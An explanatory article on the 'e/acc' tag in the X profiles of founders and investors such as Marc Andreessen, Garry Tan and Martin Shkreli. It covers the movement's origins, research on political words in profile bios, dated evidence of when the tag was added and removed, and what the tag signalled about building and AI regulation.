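# The "e/acc" tag in the social media profiles of founders and investors

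## What is e/acc, and what does a tag in a profile do?

Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a loosely organised movement that wants faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023. That year, several well-known technology founders and investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, added "e/acc" to their profiles there. The tag's meaning to a reader depends partly on what the movement believes and partly on how a Twitter profile works.

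### The movement and its name

In May 2022, an account named Beff Jezos, a pun on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, wrote "Introducing effective accelerationism." Several users asked in reply what e/acc was. Jezos described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, later admitted that the post had been a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious provocation. The author remained anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

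His co-founder posts as Bayeslord. The two met in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Julia Steinberg, writing in The Free Press, traces the movement to a late-night Space they hosted in the same month as the announcement. Their early conversations drew fewer than ten people. In the transcript at diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos describes what brought the group together by saying, "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety."

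"EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. The movement started with charitable giving, and part of it now funds and works on AI safety, meaning research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, up to human extinction. The name "effective accelerationism" keeps the first word and replaces the second, a jab that anyone who knew the older movement would recognize. "Accelerationism" had its own history, which the columnist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, connects to the British philosopher Nick Land, who had written years earlier that capitalism and AI would accelerate towards a point at which technology escaped human containment.

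The movement also disparaged its opponents as "decels" (short for decelerationists), who want to slow technology down, and "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe. "Builder" is startup culture's approving word for someone who makes products or companies, and it long predates e/acc. Roose quotes Verdon telling listeners in a Twitter Space that he had wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes.

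Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the reasoning behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022. They claim that life arose because physics favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy from their surroundings, and that intelligence and markets carry the same process further. They see capitalism as a form of intelligence that discovers what is useful by letting many competitors try many things. In their view, regulators cannot steer such a system well, because they work from simple models of something chaotic and their rules reduce the variety that adaptation depends on. They conclude that people should help speed up the process and let the free market find uses for each new technology.

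The step about variety relies on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in genetics. As the two founders state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to firms and regulations by analogy, without deriving it for either. Physics favouring an outcome also doesn't mean that anyone ought to pursue it. A reader who commented under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the ground that the universe wills her nutrients back into the ecosystem.

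Some of the conclusions e/acc's founders draw go well beyond ordinary enthusiasm for technology. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to leave the human body behind on its way to the stars. Their practical advice is much more familiar, since opposition to regulation was, as Roose remarks, already standard techno-libertarian doctrine in Silicon Valley. A person could accept the advice to build faster and regulate less without holding any opinion on thermodynamics, so "e/acc" in a profile doesn't show how much of the theory the profile's owner accepts.

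### Why founders watch Andreessen and Tan

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become very large. He is also one of the industry's best-known essayists. The startup boom of the 2010s took its slogan from his 2011 article "Why Software Is Eating the World".

Garry Tan is president of Y Combinator, an incubator that takes in start-ups at a very early stage, advises them and presents them to investors at its "demo days". According to The New Atlantis, founders in the 2010s treated its motto, "Make something people want", as canon. Tan is also active in San Francisco politics, where he has organised recall campaigns and supported GrowSF, a group that tech workers founded to change how the city is run. The Free Press lists him as an investor in Extropic, the start-up of e/acc's founder, Verdon.

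Most founders need outside funding before their company earns any money. Andreessen and Tan each lead one of the main firms that provide it, so founders who want that funding have a reason to study what the two men post and seem to admire. An "e/acc" tag therefore has more influence in their profiles than in a stranger's.

### Display name and bio

A Twitter profile has two places for a tag. One is the display name, which is the name the owner chooses to show, as distinct from the handle that begins with an @ sign. The display name appears in bold at the start of each post, according to a guide to the site by the University of Michigan IHPI, a health-policy institute. Anyone who scrolls past a post or reply therefore sees the tag, whatever the post is about. The tag can also appear outside the platform, because under X's *Display requirements* a broadcaster that puts a post on screen should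 show the user's full name beside the text.

The bio is a self-description of at most 160 characters on the profile page. Most of its readers opened the profile to see whose account it was. A tag in the bio is therefore seen mainly by people looking up the owner, while a tag in the display name appears every time the owner posts or replies.

X's user search matches keywords against usernames, display names and bios, according to MCPBundles, which sells software connections to the site. Outside tools have long searched bios too. In *Tool of the week for journalists*, the trade site Journalism.co.uk recommended one of them, Followerwonk, for finding sources, and reported that it turned up 188 self-described London cabbies. A tag can therefore help sympathisers find one another and help reporters find them.

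Adding or deleting a tag takes seconds. X's *How to customize your profile* gives the same steps for the display name and the bio: open "Edit profile", type, and press "Save". Under X's current rules, an account that pays for the blue checkmark temporarily loses it after changing its display name, and can't change the name again until staff have reviewed the account. Changing the bio doesn't trigger this review. X also shows an account's current display name on its old posts, so deleting the tag from the name removes it from those posts too. Anyone who later wants to know who had the tag, and when, has to rely on screenshots, archived copies and press reports.

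### Earlier markers

People had marked their profiles in similar ways for years. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a Twitter user who called the tag "pronouns for tech people". She also reports that Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared it to students putting their university's name in their bios. Thelot's explanation was that people like to associate themselves with a larger body that reflects well on them. Technology investors had a more recent precedent in the Bored Apes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon portraits that buyers owned as blockchain tokens and displayed as profile pictures in 2021 and 2022.

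The comparisons are useful up to a point. A university name is a factual claim that somebody could check. A Bored Ape cost its buyer money, often hundreds of thousands of dollars at the height of the craze. Pronouns show other people how to refer to the owner. The e/acc tag is free, proves nothing about its owner and requires nothing of the reader. It shows which side the owner is on, and Thelot thinks such labels attract people partly because they come with a common enemy. In this respect the tag most resembles political words such as "Republican" or "MAGA", and researchers have done a fair amount of work on how those appear in and disappear from profiles.

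### What researchers have learned from words in bios

The basic method comes from the sociologists Rogers and Jones, in *Using Twitter Bios to Measure Changes in Self-Identity* (2021). Starting in March 2015, they collected a random 1% of public tweets, kept those from accounts set to English and an American time zone, and saved the bio attached to each tweet. This gave them about 20 million users over four years. They kept one bio per user per year and counted the users whose bios contained at least one of thirteen explicitly political words, such as "liberal", "conservative", "socialist" and "Republican".

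In 2015 they found 41 such users in every 10,000, and in 2018 they found 77. The figure for religious words rose only from 65 to 69, so by 2018 Americans on Twitter were more likely to describe themselves by their politics than by their faith. New users don't explain all of the increase, because the trend also appeared among the roughly 3.5 million users the researchers observed in all four years.

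Rogers and Jones use the bio as a proxy for identity, meaning how a person wishes to be seen. They acknowledge that their sample omits people who read but never post, that they chose the word lists themselves, and that a word may spread only because it has replaced an older one with the same meaning. The last problem applies to e/acc, since an investor who had favoured rapid technological development and light regulation for twenty years might have added the tag in 2023 without changing his mind about anything.

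A new political label can spread quickly. Jones and Cotfas (2021), in *A dataset for the study of identity at scale*, extended the count to 2020 and to every word common enough to measure. Fewer than 1 user in 10,000 had "maga" in a bio in 2015. The figure rose to 6 per 10,000 in 2016 and 70 in 2020, still under 1% of users. In the same dataset, about 52% of users present in all six years edited their profile in any given year.

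Pronouns spread further. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, found a pronoun list in the bios of 4.61% of active American users in the first half of 2022. They then examined the connections of about 3,000 users with such a list and as many without. Users with pronouns followed other users with pronouns, and were followed by them, more often than chance would predict. People may copy the markers they see around them, or similar people may follow each other in the first place. Tucker and Jones say their data fit either explanation. The same doubt applies to any claim that a famous investor's tag caused his followers to adopt it.

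None of this work counts "e/acc" itself, and the data in all three studies end before 2023. A fourth study examines what happens when a label becomes awkward to display, which the others cover only briefly. In *Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity?*, Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2022) checked the bios of about 117,000 American users every day from June 2020 to March 2021. All had expressed support for a party or its leading figures during that period, and the two parties had roughly equal numbers of supporters. The attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 came about seven months into the period.

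In the three weeks before the attack, about 0.5% of users on each side removed the partisan words from their profiles. In the three weeks after it, 7% of Republican users and 1% of Democratic users did. Of the Republicans who had removed their words in the first week, only 6% had restored them by the end of the study, almost two months later.

The design is stronger than a simple count because the Democratic users show what would probably have happened without the attack. But as Eady and colleagues acknowledge, the bios do not show why users deleted "Republican" or "MAGA". Some may have stopped thinking of themselves that way, and others may have kept their views but decided that the word had become too damaging to display.

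## Which founders and investors added the tag, and when?

In 2023, journalists reported seeing "e/acc" in the profiles of Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive. The same journalists also wrote about other founders and investors who liked the movement, but didn't report seeing the tag in any of their individual profiles.

An archived copy of a profile would be the best evidence, because it shows the name, bio and date together. A post by the profile's owner about adding the tag would be nearly as good. The evidence for Andreessen, Tan and Shkreli is weaker, because it comes from reporters who wrote that they had seen the tag. Their reports show that the tag was there by a certain date, but not when it was added.

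### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen took an interest in the movement before the earliest known report of a tag. On 11 March 2023 he recommended a podcast episode on AI safety with Bayeslord and Beff Jezos, calling it "a gift" that such content was free, according to upcarta (2023), a site that collects public recommendations. The site lists his name without the tag, but it may use its own label for him, so the listing doesn't show whether his profile had the tag that March.

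On 7 September, The Irish Times reported that Andreessen and Tan had both added the tag to their profiles, and that the label had "begun popping up" on the platform. *Inside e/acc, the new religion in Silicon Valley*, an undated summary by the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes the movement as attracting both men "since this summer". That would fit them adding the tag in mid-2023, although the newsletter doesn't mention profiles.

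Andreessen added the tag at least 39 days before he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), his long essay in praise of technology, on 16 October. The movement was more than a year old by then. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, nevertheless described e/acc as a subculture inspired by Andreessen, and specifically by the manifesto. Some European founders may well have learned of e/acc through the manifesto.

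It is less clear where in his profile Andreessen put the tag. The Irish Times and Roose wrote only of his "profile". Santiago Cortés reported the tag in the "bios and display names" of Andreessen and Tan, which could mean that both men had it in both places, or that one had it in his name and the other in his bio. When the manifesto came out, 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* placed the tag in his "Twitter handle". This is literally wrong, since his handle was @pmarca, but people often say "handle" when they mean the display name and rarely when they mean the bio.

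Mother Jones (2024) gives a reason to doubt that reading. Its article on e/acc discusses Andreessen at some length, but its examples of people with the tag in their display names are Tan and Shkreli. Andreessen would have been the obvious example if his display name had included the tag too. Neither clue is strong enough to settle the question.

Andreessen also posted "E/acc!" on 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many e/acc supporters blamed the firing on people who feared AI, and Andreessen's post was part of a reaction that Lichtenberg (2023) summed up in Fortune as "I told you so." The post is better evidence of his sympathies than any journalist's description because the words are his own. It doesn't show whether or when he added the tag to his profile, since anyone can post the term without editing a profile.

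### Garry Tan

It is clearer where Tan put the tag, because Mother Jones reported that he and Shkreli had added "e/acc" to their display names "as a badge of pride". The article is in the January/February 2024 issue, but it says Altman was fired "this month" and mentions that Forbes named Guillaume Verdon in early December. Mother Jones therefore probably looked at the profiles in November or early December 2023. With the Irish Times report, that makes two sightings of Tan's tag, two to three months apart. Roose, also writing in December, said only that Tan had signalled his support, which is consistent with both reports.

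The Irish Times wrongly called Tan a co-founder of Y Combinator. Y Combinator's *Garry Tan* lists him as president and chief executive, and as a partner from 2011 to 2015. He co-founded Posterous, a blogging platform that Twitter later bought, and Initialized Capital, an investment firm.

Y Combinator's own vocabulary may have caused the confusion. *Welcome Home, Garry Tan*, the firm's announcement of his appointment, describes him as "a YC founder in the summer of 2008", meaning that he founded a company that Y Combinator funded, Posterous. The mistake is a reason for some caution about the article, but not a strong reason to doubt the tag. A columnist could more easily misremember a career than misreport a tag on a public page that anyone could open that day, and Mother Jones later reported the tag as well.

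### Martin Shkreli

In 2015, while running the drug company Turing, Shkreli became notorious as the "Pharma Bro" who raised the price of medicine. By the time of the e/acc craze, he had been convicted of fraud and had become a medical AI entrepreneur, as Dodds wrote in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

Besides the report in Mother Jones, two Fortune articles from 2015 accidentally show Martin Shkreli's tag. Fortune (2015) covered his complaint about fundraising emails from Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign and embedded a post he made on 19 October 2015, which appears under the name "Martin Shkreli (e/acc)". A Fortune article from that December shows the same name beside another post. Nobody used the term "e/acc" in 2015. Fortune's site most likely reloaded the posts years later, when Shkreli had the tag, and stored the name that Twitter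 then supplied.

The Fortune pages confirm that Shkreli put the tag in brackets after his name, but they don't show when he added it. The date beside his name is more than six years before the movement began, so it can't be taken as the date he adopted the tag.

### People who liked the movement

The usual source for a longer list is the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, which named five people whose attention e/acc had caught: Andreessen, Tan, Chris Prucha, Ciaran Lee and Jim O'Neill. Prucha co-founded Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Lee co-founded Intercom, which makes customer-service software. O'Neill was a science investor and former government official. The magazine reported that some of the five put the tag in their display names and bios, but did not identify them.

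Other reporters saw the tag in Andreessen's and Tan's profiles, which is enough to make the sentence true whether or not Prucha, Lee and O'Neill added it to theirs. On this evidence, those three count as sympathisers, though an archived profile from late 2023 could show that any of them had added the tag.

It is also unclear whether two European founders linked to the movement had the tag in their profiles. In December 2023, Smith, writing for the start-up news site Sifted, called the tag founders' new "profile badge of honour" and described Peadar Coyle, co-founder of the London audio company AudioStack, as a "card-carrying member" of the e/acc community. The phrase suggests that Coyle was keen on the movement, and his remarks in the interview support this, but Smith never states that Coyle's profile had the tag. Nor does Smith state this about Arturo de Pablo, a Madrid founder who said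 in an interview with Smith that he shared the movement's outlook.

Erik Kannike, chief strategy officer of the Estonian defence company SensusQ, was trying to establish "eu/acc", for European acceleration, a sub-label with a friendlier view of regulation. Smith doesn't report whether he put it in his profile, but if he did, it would have marked a partial disagreement with e/acc.

Dodds adds the investor Nick Davidov, who told The Independent what e/acc meant to him. Dodds also names Andreessen, Tan and Shkreli as supporters but doesn't mention their profiles. From an article like this alone, readers couldn't tell who had added the tag and who had only praised the movement. The wider category of supporters can stretch to include even Sam Altman, who, Roose recounts, once replied to Beff Jezos with the joke "you cannot out-accelerate me". That joke is weak evidence even of sympathy for the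 movement.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Where the tag stood | Dated reports of the tag | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Unsettled | The Irish Times, 7 September 2023; Roose, December 2023 | Several press reports agree that he had it |
| Garry Tan | President and chief executive, Y Combinator | Display name, perhaps bio too | The Irish Times, 7 September 2023; Mother Jones, January/February 2024 | Several press reports agree that he had it |
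| Martin Shkreli | Medical AI entrepreneur | Display name | Mother Jones, January/February 2024 | One press report, plus the name stored on Fortune's pages |
| Chris Prucha | Co-founder, Notion | Not reported | None | Sympathiser; may be among the "some" in The New Atlantis |
| Ciaran Lee | Co-founder, Intercom | Not reported | None | As for Prucha |
| Jim O'Neill | Science investor | Not reported | None | As for Prucha |
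| Peadar Coyle | Co-founder, AudioStack | Not reported | None | Sympathiser, from his interview with Smith |
| Arturo de Pablo | Founder of an AI start-up in Madrid | Not reported | None | Sympathiser, from his interview with Smith |
| Erik Kannike | Chief strategy officer, SensusQ | Not reported | None | Promoted the sub-label eu/acc |
| Nick Davidov | AI investor | Not reported | None | Sympathiser, from his interview with Dodds |

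### How many accounts had the tag?

Nobody appears to have published a count of profiles with the tag. Santiago Cortés reported that Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer and an editor of the AI publication The Gradient, noticed it on more and more profiles a few months before December 2023. Her impression was that many of the tagged accounts belonged to Silicon Valley figures with blue checkmarks, and many more to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to be grouped with them. Both observations suggest that the tag spread in the second half of 2023, around the time of the Irish Times report, but neither indicates whether the total was in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

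Other figures from those months don't show how many people added the tag. The Beff Jezos account had about 67,100 followers when Santiago Cortés wrote, but an account's followers include critics, reporters and people who enjoy the jokes. Dodds reports that one e/acc gathering drew about 65 people and that hundreds went to a themed club night in November, but someone can go to a party without editing a profile. Grimes, the musician who played at the club night, told people that she deeply disagreed with the movement. There was no membership list to consult either. Malcolm Collins, who promotes higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that the movement didn't seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that".

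Someone with tweets from 2023 could still estimate the rate of "e/acc" using the method that Rogers and Jones used for political words. The search would have to cover display names as well as bios, or it would miss anyone who, like Shkreli, had the tag only in the display name. It would also need a rule for sub-labels, of which Santiago Cortés counted at least seven, because a search for "e/acc" would miss "eu/acc". Somebody would also have to read a sample of the matches, because some people will have used the tag to mock it.

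### When did the adopters remove it?

Tan had removed the tag by April 2026. *Get live statistics and analysis of Garry Tan's profile on X*, a page from the X analytics company SuperX, shows his display name that month as "Garry Tan". His bio describes him as an "SF Dem accelerating the boom loop" and does not include the tag. The last dated record of the tag in his profile is from late 2023, so he could have removed it at any time between then and April 2026.

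The interval for Shkreli may be much shorter. A July 2026 copy of SuperX's account data for him has no "e/acc" in the name or the bio. The same page has an older, apparently machine-written description of the account, according to which he "lists e/acc and even an MIT email on the profile". It mentions one of his posts from 3 October 2025, so SuperX must have generated it after that date. If the description is accurate, Shkreli kept the tag for nearly two years after the Mother Jones report and dropped it within about the next nine months.

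Automatically written descriptions often contain errors, and this one could have picked up "e/acc" from somewhere other than the profile. But the MIT address does appear in Shkreli's bio, so the software probably used a version of the profile. This makes a late removal of the tag plausible but doesn't confirm it.

The latest of these reports of the tag in Andreessen's profile is from December 2023, when Roose wrote that the profile "now includes" it. None of the reports establishes that he later removed it.

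It is hard to tell when someone added the tag, partly because X doesn't show visitors a profile's edit history. Copies held elsewhere survive an edit, but a single page can combine material from different dates. Fortune's page combines a post from 2015 with a name from 2022 or later. SuperX's page for Shkreli lists about 440,000 followers in the description and about 561,000 in the account data.

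The press is also more likely to report that a famous investor has added an odd new label than that they have quietly deleted it a year or two later, because the deletion usually isn't news. Researchers can avoid this bias only by tracking profiles as they change. Eady and colleagues did this with daily checks, which let them date each deletion to within about a day. For the e/acc adopters, the published sightings are months or years apart.

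## What did the tag say about ambition and the founder's role?

Several of the people who took up e/acc in 2023 were not building AI. Chris Prucha was known for note-taking software. Augustus Doricko, a 23-year-old whom Steinberg interviewed for The Free Press, was using drones to seed clouds and bring rain to farmland. The dispute about how fast AI laboratories should move doesn't explain their interest. E/acc seems to have attracted them because it also took a position on whether starting a company and making things was still something to be proud of.

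In *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova argues that e/acc revived an ambition that the technology industry had lost in the 2010s. She writes about the industry's culture and counts herself among the people who "identify with tech", so she is not a neutral observer. According to her project page, *tech culture* on nadia.xyz, Emergent Ventures funded the start of her research with a grant, and other sponsors joined later.

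### How the industry lost its pride

Asparouhova begins with the start-up boom, when the public enjoyed stories about young founders who got rich overnight. She thinks the ambition of those years was already weak. In his 2014 book *Zero to One*, the investor Peter Thiel had distinguished definite optimists, who picture a better future and work to a plan for reaching it, from indefinite optimists, who expect the future to be better without knowing how. Asparouhova puts most founders of the period among the indefinite optimists. They pitched companies as "Uber for trucking" and applied software to industries they didn't understand.

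In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025), Asparouhova traces the public's turn against technologists from the 2013 protests against Google's commuter buses, through the anger over the 2016 presidential election, to the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. She argues that these events made a generation of technologists ask for the first time why they deserved their position. Some decided they had done harm and took up the ethics of technology. Others joined the New Right or began to study what makes societies progress, and Garry Tan and his allies went into San Francisco politics.

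Venture capital funding fell in 2022, which made life much harder for new companies. Asparouhova gives the fall less weight in her argument than the backlash. She uses it to explain why some technologists welcomed AI regulation: with the best years of software start-ups over, it was perhaps reassuring to work on something important enough to regulate. She also says AI boosted the industry's morale, but she doesn't show that the fall in funding led anyone to e/acc.

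In her account, e/acc stood out because it told technologists they had nothing to be ashamed of. She quotes Guillaume Verdon, speaking in a Twitter Space as Beff Jezos, on engineers at large companies who had come to hate themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". He offered e/acc as the remedy, an ideology with builders as its heroes. Asparouhova told McCarty Carino (2025), in *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, that e/acc let people in technology say they were proud of their work.

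### The builder and the "wagie"

Asparouhova contrasts the builder with the "wagie" (slang, from "wage"), an engineer who settles for a comfortable job at a large company and pursues promotions "instead of making history". She describes e/acc as a litmus test that separates people who collect a salary without much thought from those who believe that technology is a place to build the future. She also counts employees of overfunded start-ups as wagies, so the test is more about a person's attitude than the size of the employer.

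Verdon's own career supplied the model. He told an interviewer in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* that he had felt isolated at Google X, Google's research arm, because the secrecy of his project kept him from socializing even with colleagues. He turned to Twitter Spaces to find people to talk to. In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a podcast interview, he recounts that he later quit, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors. In the March 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, he advised other frustrated engineers to quit and build a company.

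Some speakers in that Space also treated building as a qualification for having opinions. Amjad Masad, who founded the coding platform Replit, asked of the movement's opponents, "what have these people ever built?" Bayeslord could think only of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The joke shows how someone who had made a product could dismiss a critic who hadn't, without answering the criticism.

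The contrast is less clear than Asparouhova's litmus test suggests. She says many of the accounts in the early late-night conversations belonged to employees of large technology companies, who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. According to The Free Press, an OpenAI employee designed the movement's logo. E/acc was at first partly a place where employees could imagine being builders. An employee who added the tag might only have hoped to become one, so the tag didn't show who had left a safe job.

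### What is left for a founder to do?

E/acc's theory fits poorly with its praise of founders. One of the four summary points in its manifesto is that nobody can stop the acceleration. If progress will happen anyway, it is hard to see why the people who bring it about would be heroic.

Verdon told Fridman that beliefs about the future are partly self-fulfilling, so widespread pessimism makes a bad future more likely and confidence in one's own agency makes a good one more likely. In the March 2023 Space, he described markets and technology as a single "techno-capital machine" that rewards whatever proves useful. He said each person should find where they can contribute most to it, and that the word "effective" in the movement's name refers to this.

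The appeal to belief gives founders something to do, but if pessimism can make the future worse, acceleration isn't inevitable. The picture of the machine keeps acceleration inevitable but gives the founder a smaller part, as a useful contributor to a process with its own direction. Daniel Bashir, the machine-learning engineer who had watched the tag spread, told Santiago Cortés that he found the emphasis on inevitability "kind of ahistorical". Few founders can have added the tag because they had settled this question, but they could use its praise for building.

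The tag's position on ambition is similarly unclear. Asparouhova presents e/acc as part of a turn towards definite optimism, but she also quotes an anonymous supporter who told readers to build a family, a start-up or a spaceship and promised that "existence will take care of the rest." That is close to Thiel's description of an indefinite optimist. She concedes that e/acc has no agenda and calls it a "cultural mirror". Investing 101's *It's Time To Build... But Build What?* has the same complaint in its title. E/acc is best read as leaving the plan to the individual builder. Doricko, whose company had six employees at the time, planned to end drought in the American West and extend the Great Plains into Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

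### Pride and a common enemy

Bashir's observations support Asparouhova's emphasis on builders. He told Santiago Cortés that people who felt aligned with the movement tied their identities "very strongly to their statuses as 'builders' or founders", and that many founders seemed to share its outlook. He was less sure that they needed a label for it, saying that people can hold opinions without calling themselves something like an "effective pragmatist".

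Ruby Justice Thelot compared the tag to a university's name in a student's bio. He said on the Boys Club podcast that a label like e/acc is an "identity wrapper" that presents the work of people in technology as good and gives them a common enemy. Santiago Cortés identifies that enemy as the doomers and the "safetycels", a mocking name for people who put safety first.

Pride in building could also set founders against newspapers or large technology companies such as Google, as well as AI safety researchers. Peadar Coyle, the London founder, complained to Smith that the press forgets how much good technology can do, and suggested that journalists were defensive because technology companies had damaged their business. Antonio García Martínez, a founder and author, told The Free Press that once-revolutionary technology companies had become "the Man", and that e/acc reminded him of the Silicon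 Valley he had joined in 2008 after leaving Wall Street.

### What the adopters said about their reasons

Andreessen came closest to giving reasons in the March 2023 Space, about six months before the first dated report of his tag. The diyhpl.us transcript is informal and may not have his exact words. He said he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist and asked the others to judge. He argued that stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s and that without growth, politics turns into a fight over fixed resources, so society needs more technology and material progress. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

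Andreessen also said that people who built things had once been proud of it, and that over the past fifty years the moral credit had passed to those who try to stop them. This is close to Asparouhova's account, but she describes an industry that lost its good name in the 2010s, while he describes a whole society that changed its values two generations ago. The tag, which he added to his bio according to The Free Press, gave a short name to a view he already held. His 2020 essay "It's Time to Build," written before e/acc existed, criticized the loss of building capacity throughout Western life.

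Tan doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he added the tag. The Irish Times took it as a signal of support, and Asparouhova took such tags as "a sign of solidarity", but these are other people's interpretations. His later bio, as SuperX recorded it in April 2026, calls him a "designer/engineer who helps founders". This puts the builder before the investor, which is some evidence of how he likes to present himself.

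Other supporters gave fuller reasons, though no report shows the tag in their profiles. Prucha, who counted himself and Tan among the e/accs, told The Free Press that the movement was fighting a "two-front war", to save San Francisco and to defeat the AI doomers. He called GrowSF, which wants more housing, better mathematics teaching and a well-funded police force, the movement's "first physical manifestation". Doricko saw e/acc as his generation's revolt against nihilism, including despair about the climate. Coyle valued it as a way to band together with other innovators. Arturo de Pablo, the Madrid founder, summed it up as "Go and build it" and recalled that the early internet let "people from nowhere" learn and make things.

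These reasons fit Asparouhova's account reasonably well. All four men talk about what technology can achieve, and Prucha and Doricko barely talk about AI. But Doricko was born in 2000 and was a teenager during the worst of the backlash. He says he was rebelling against the gloom of his own generation, which is different from reacting to an industry's lost reputation.

### Does the explanation hold up?

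The backlash explains why technologists wanted a new source of pride, but not why some of them found it in e/acc. Asparouhova traces tech ethics, the New Right and the study of progress to the same events, and her 2025 list of seven movements that emerged doesn't include e/acc. The backlash also came years before the tag, so the timing needs explaining too. She would reply that an old grievance revived in 2023, when criticism that had come from outside the industry began to come from colleagues. In March of that year more than a thousand people, many of them AI technologists, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced work. That is plausible, but her evidence is mostly the movement's founders describing their own motives. She names five prominent supporters but quotes none of them on why they joined.

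Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the label offered an easy way to look like "a deep-thinking do-gooder" while the industry's impulses stayed the same. This is less flattering than Asparouhova's account but compatible with most of it. Both think e/acc brought back something old, but they disagree about whether it deserved to come back, and the motives of the people with the tag can't settle that.

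Santiago Cortés's impression that many ordinary users had the tag because they hoped to be grouped with Andreessen and Tan is harder to reconcile with the idea of a litmus test. If so, the tag was often a sign of whom its owner admired and weak evidence of what the owner had built. She inferred this from profiles and doesn't quote any of these users. Even if she was right, their admiration supports Asparouhova's broader claim, because people choose to be associated with whoever has status, and these users chose founders and their backers. Verdon had also aimed e/acc at engineers who hadn't yet built anything of their own, so a following of would-be builders is roughly what he wanted.

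It is also odd that the best-known people with a builder's tag were investors, whose main work is choosing and funding other people's companies. Both had built things earlier. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape. Tan was an early designer and engineering manager at the data company Palantir before he co-founded Posterous, and as a partner at Y Combinator he built parts of the software that its founders use. E/acc's theory also has a place for investors, because the techno-capital machine works by directing money to useful projects. Still, neither man was mainly a builder by 2023, and their tags are better described as a sign of solidarity than of membership. Both men were showing their support for founders, which is also useful for an investor to do.

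Tan has since claimed to be building again. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2026, he said that AI agents let him produce 10,000 lines of code across three projects alongside eight or nine hours of meetings, according to *Garry Tan Says A.I. Is Changing Who Gets Into YC*. The remark suggests that the head of Y Combinator still wanted founders to see him as one of them, though it came more than two years after the reports of his tag, and a line count doesn't show the code's quality.

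## What did the tag say about regulation and AI safety?

E/acc's "common enemy" became much easier to identify in 2023, when people worried about AI published two appeals that people in the industry also signed. The movement was already ten months old when the first appeared, so neither appeal could have started it. But both gave its supporters specific claims to reject, and both came out before September, when The Irish Times reported that Andreessen and Tan had the tag in their profiles.

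The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to The New Atlantis, it also called for a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly, and for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the institute has since counted 31,810.

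On 30 May, leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement proposes no law or pause, so signatories could go on training larger models, as Altman and Hassabis did.

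### How "decel" and "doomer" made one opponent

The insult "doomer" refers to a belief about where AI is heading, while "decel" refers to a preference about how fast it should go. Altman signed the extinction statement while running the laboratory that had just released GPT-4, which would make him something of a doomer but hardly a decel. A data-protection official may want strict limits on AI without thinking about extinction. Effective altruists disagree among themselves about speed, and many donate to causes unrelated to AI.

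E/acc's supporters often ignored these distinctions. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the Beff Jezos account wrote that nobody would ever again trust EAs and doomers, and described their plan as "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." In the same post, Lichtenberg reports, the account advised followers to choose boards that were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Asparouhova uses "decel" even more broadly, writing that if decels had a face in the industry, it would be the employees of large technology companies, though these employees may have no opinion on AI policy.

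The groups did overlap. Effective altruists and rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning) had championed AI safety for years while most of the industry treated it as a harmless hobby. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought them outside allies, such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and critic of social media. The pause letter combined the researchers' fears with a demand for government action. Someone who wanted to build AI quickly could easily see all this as one campaign.

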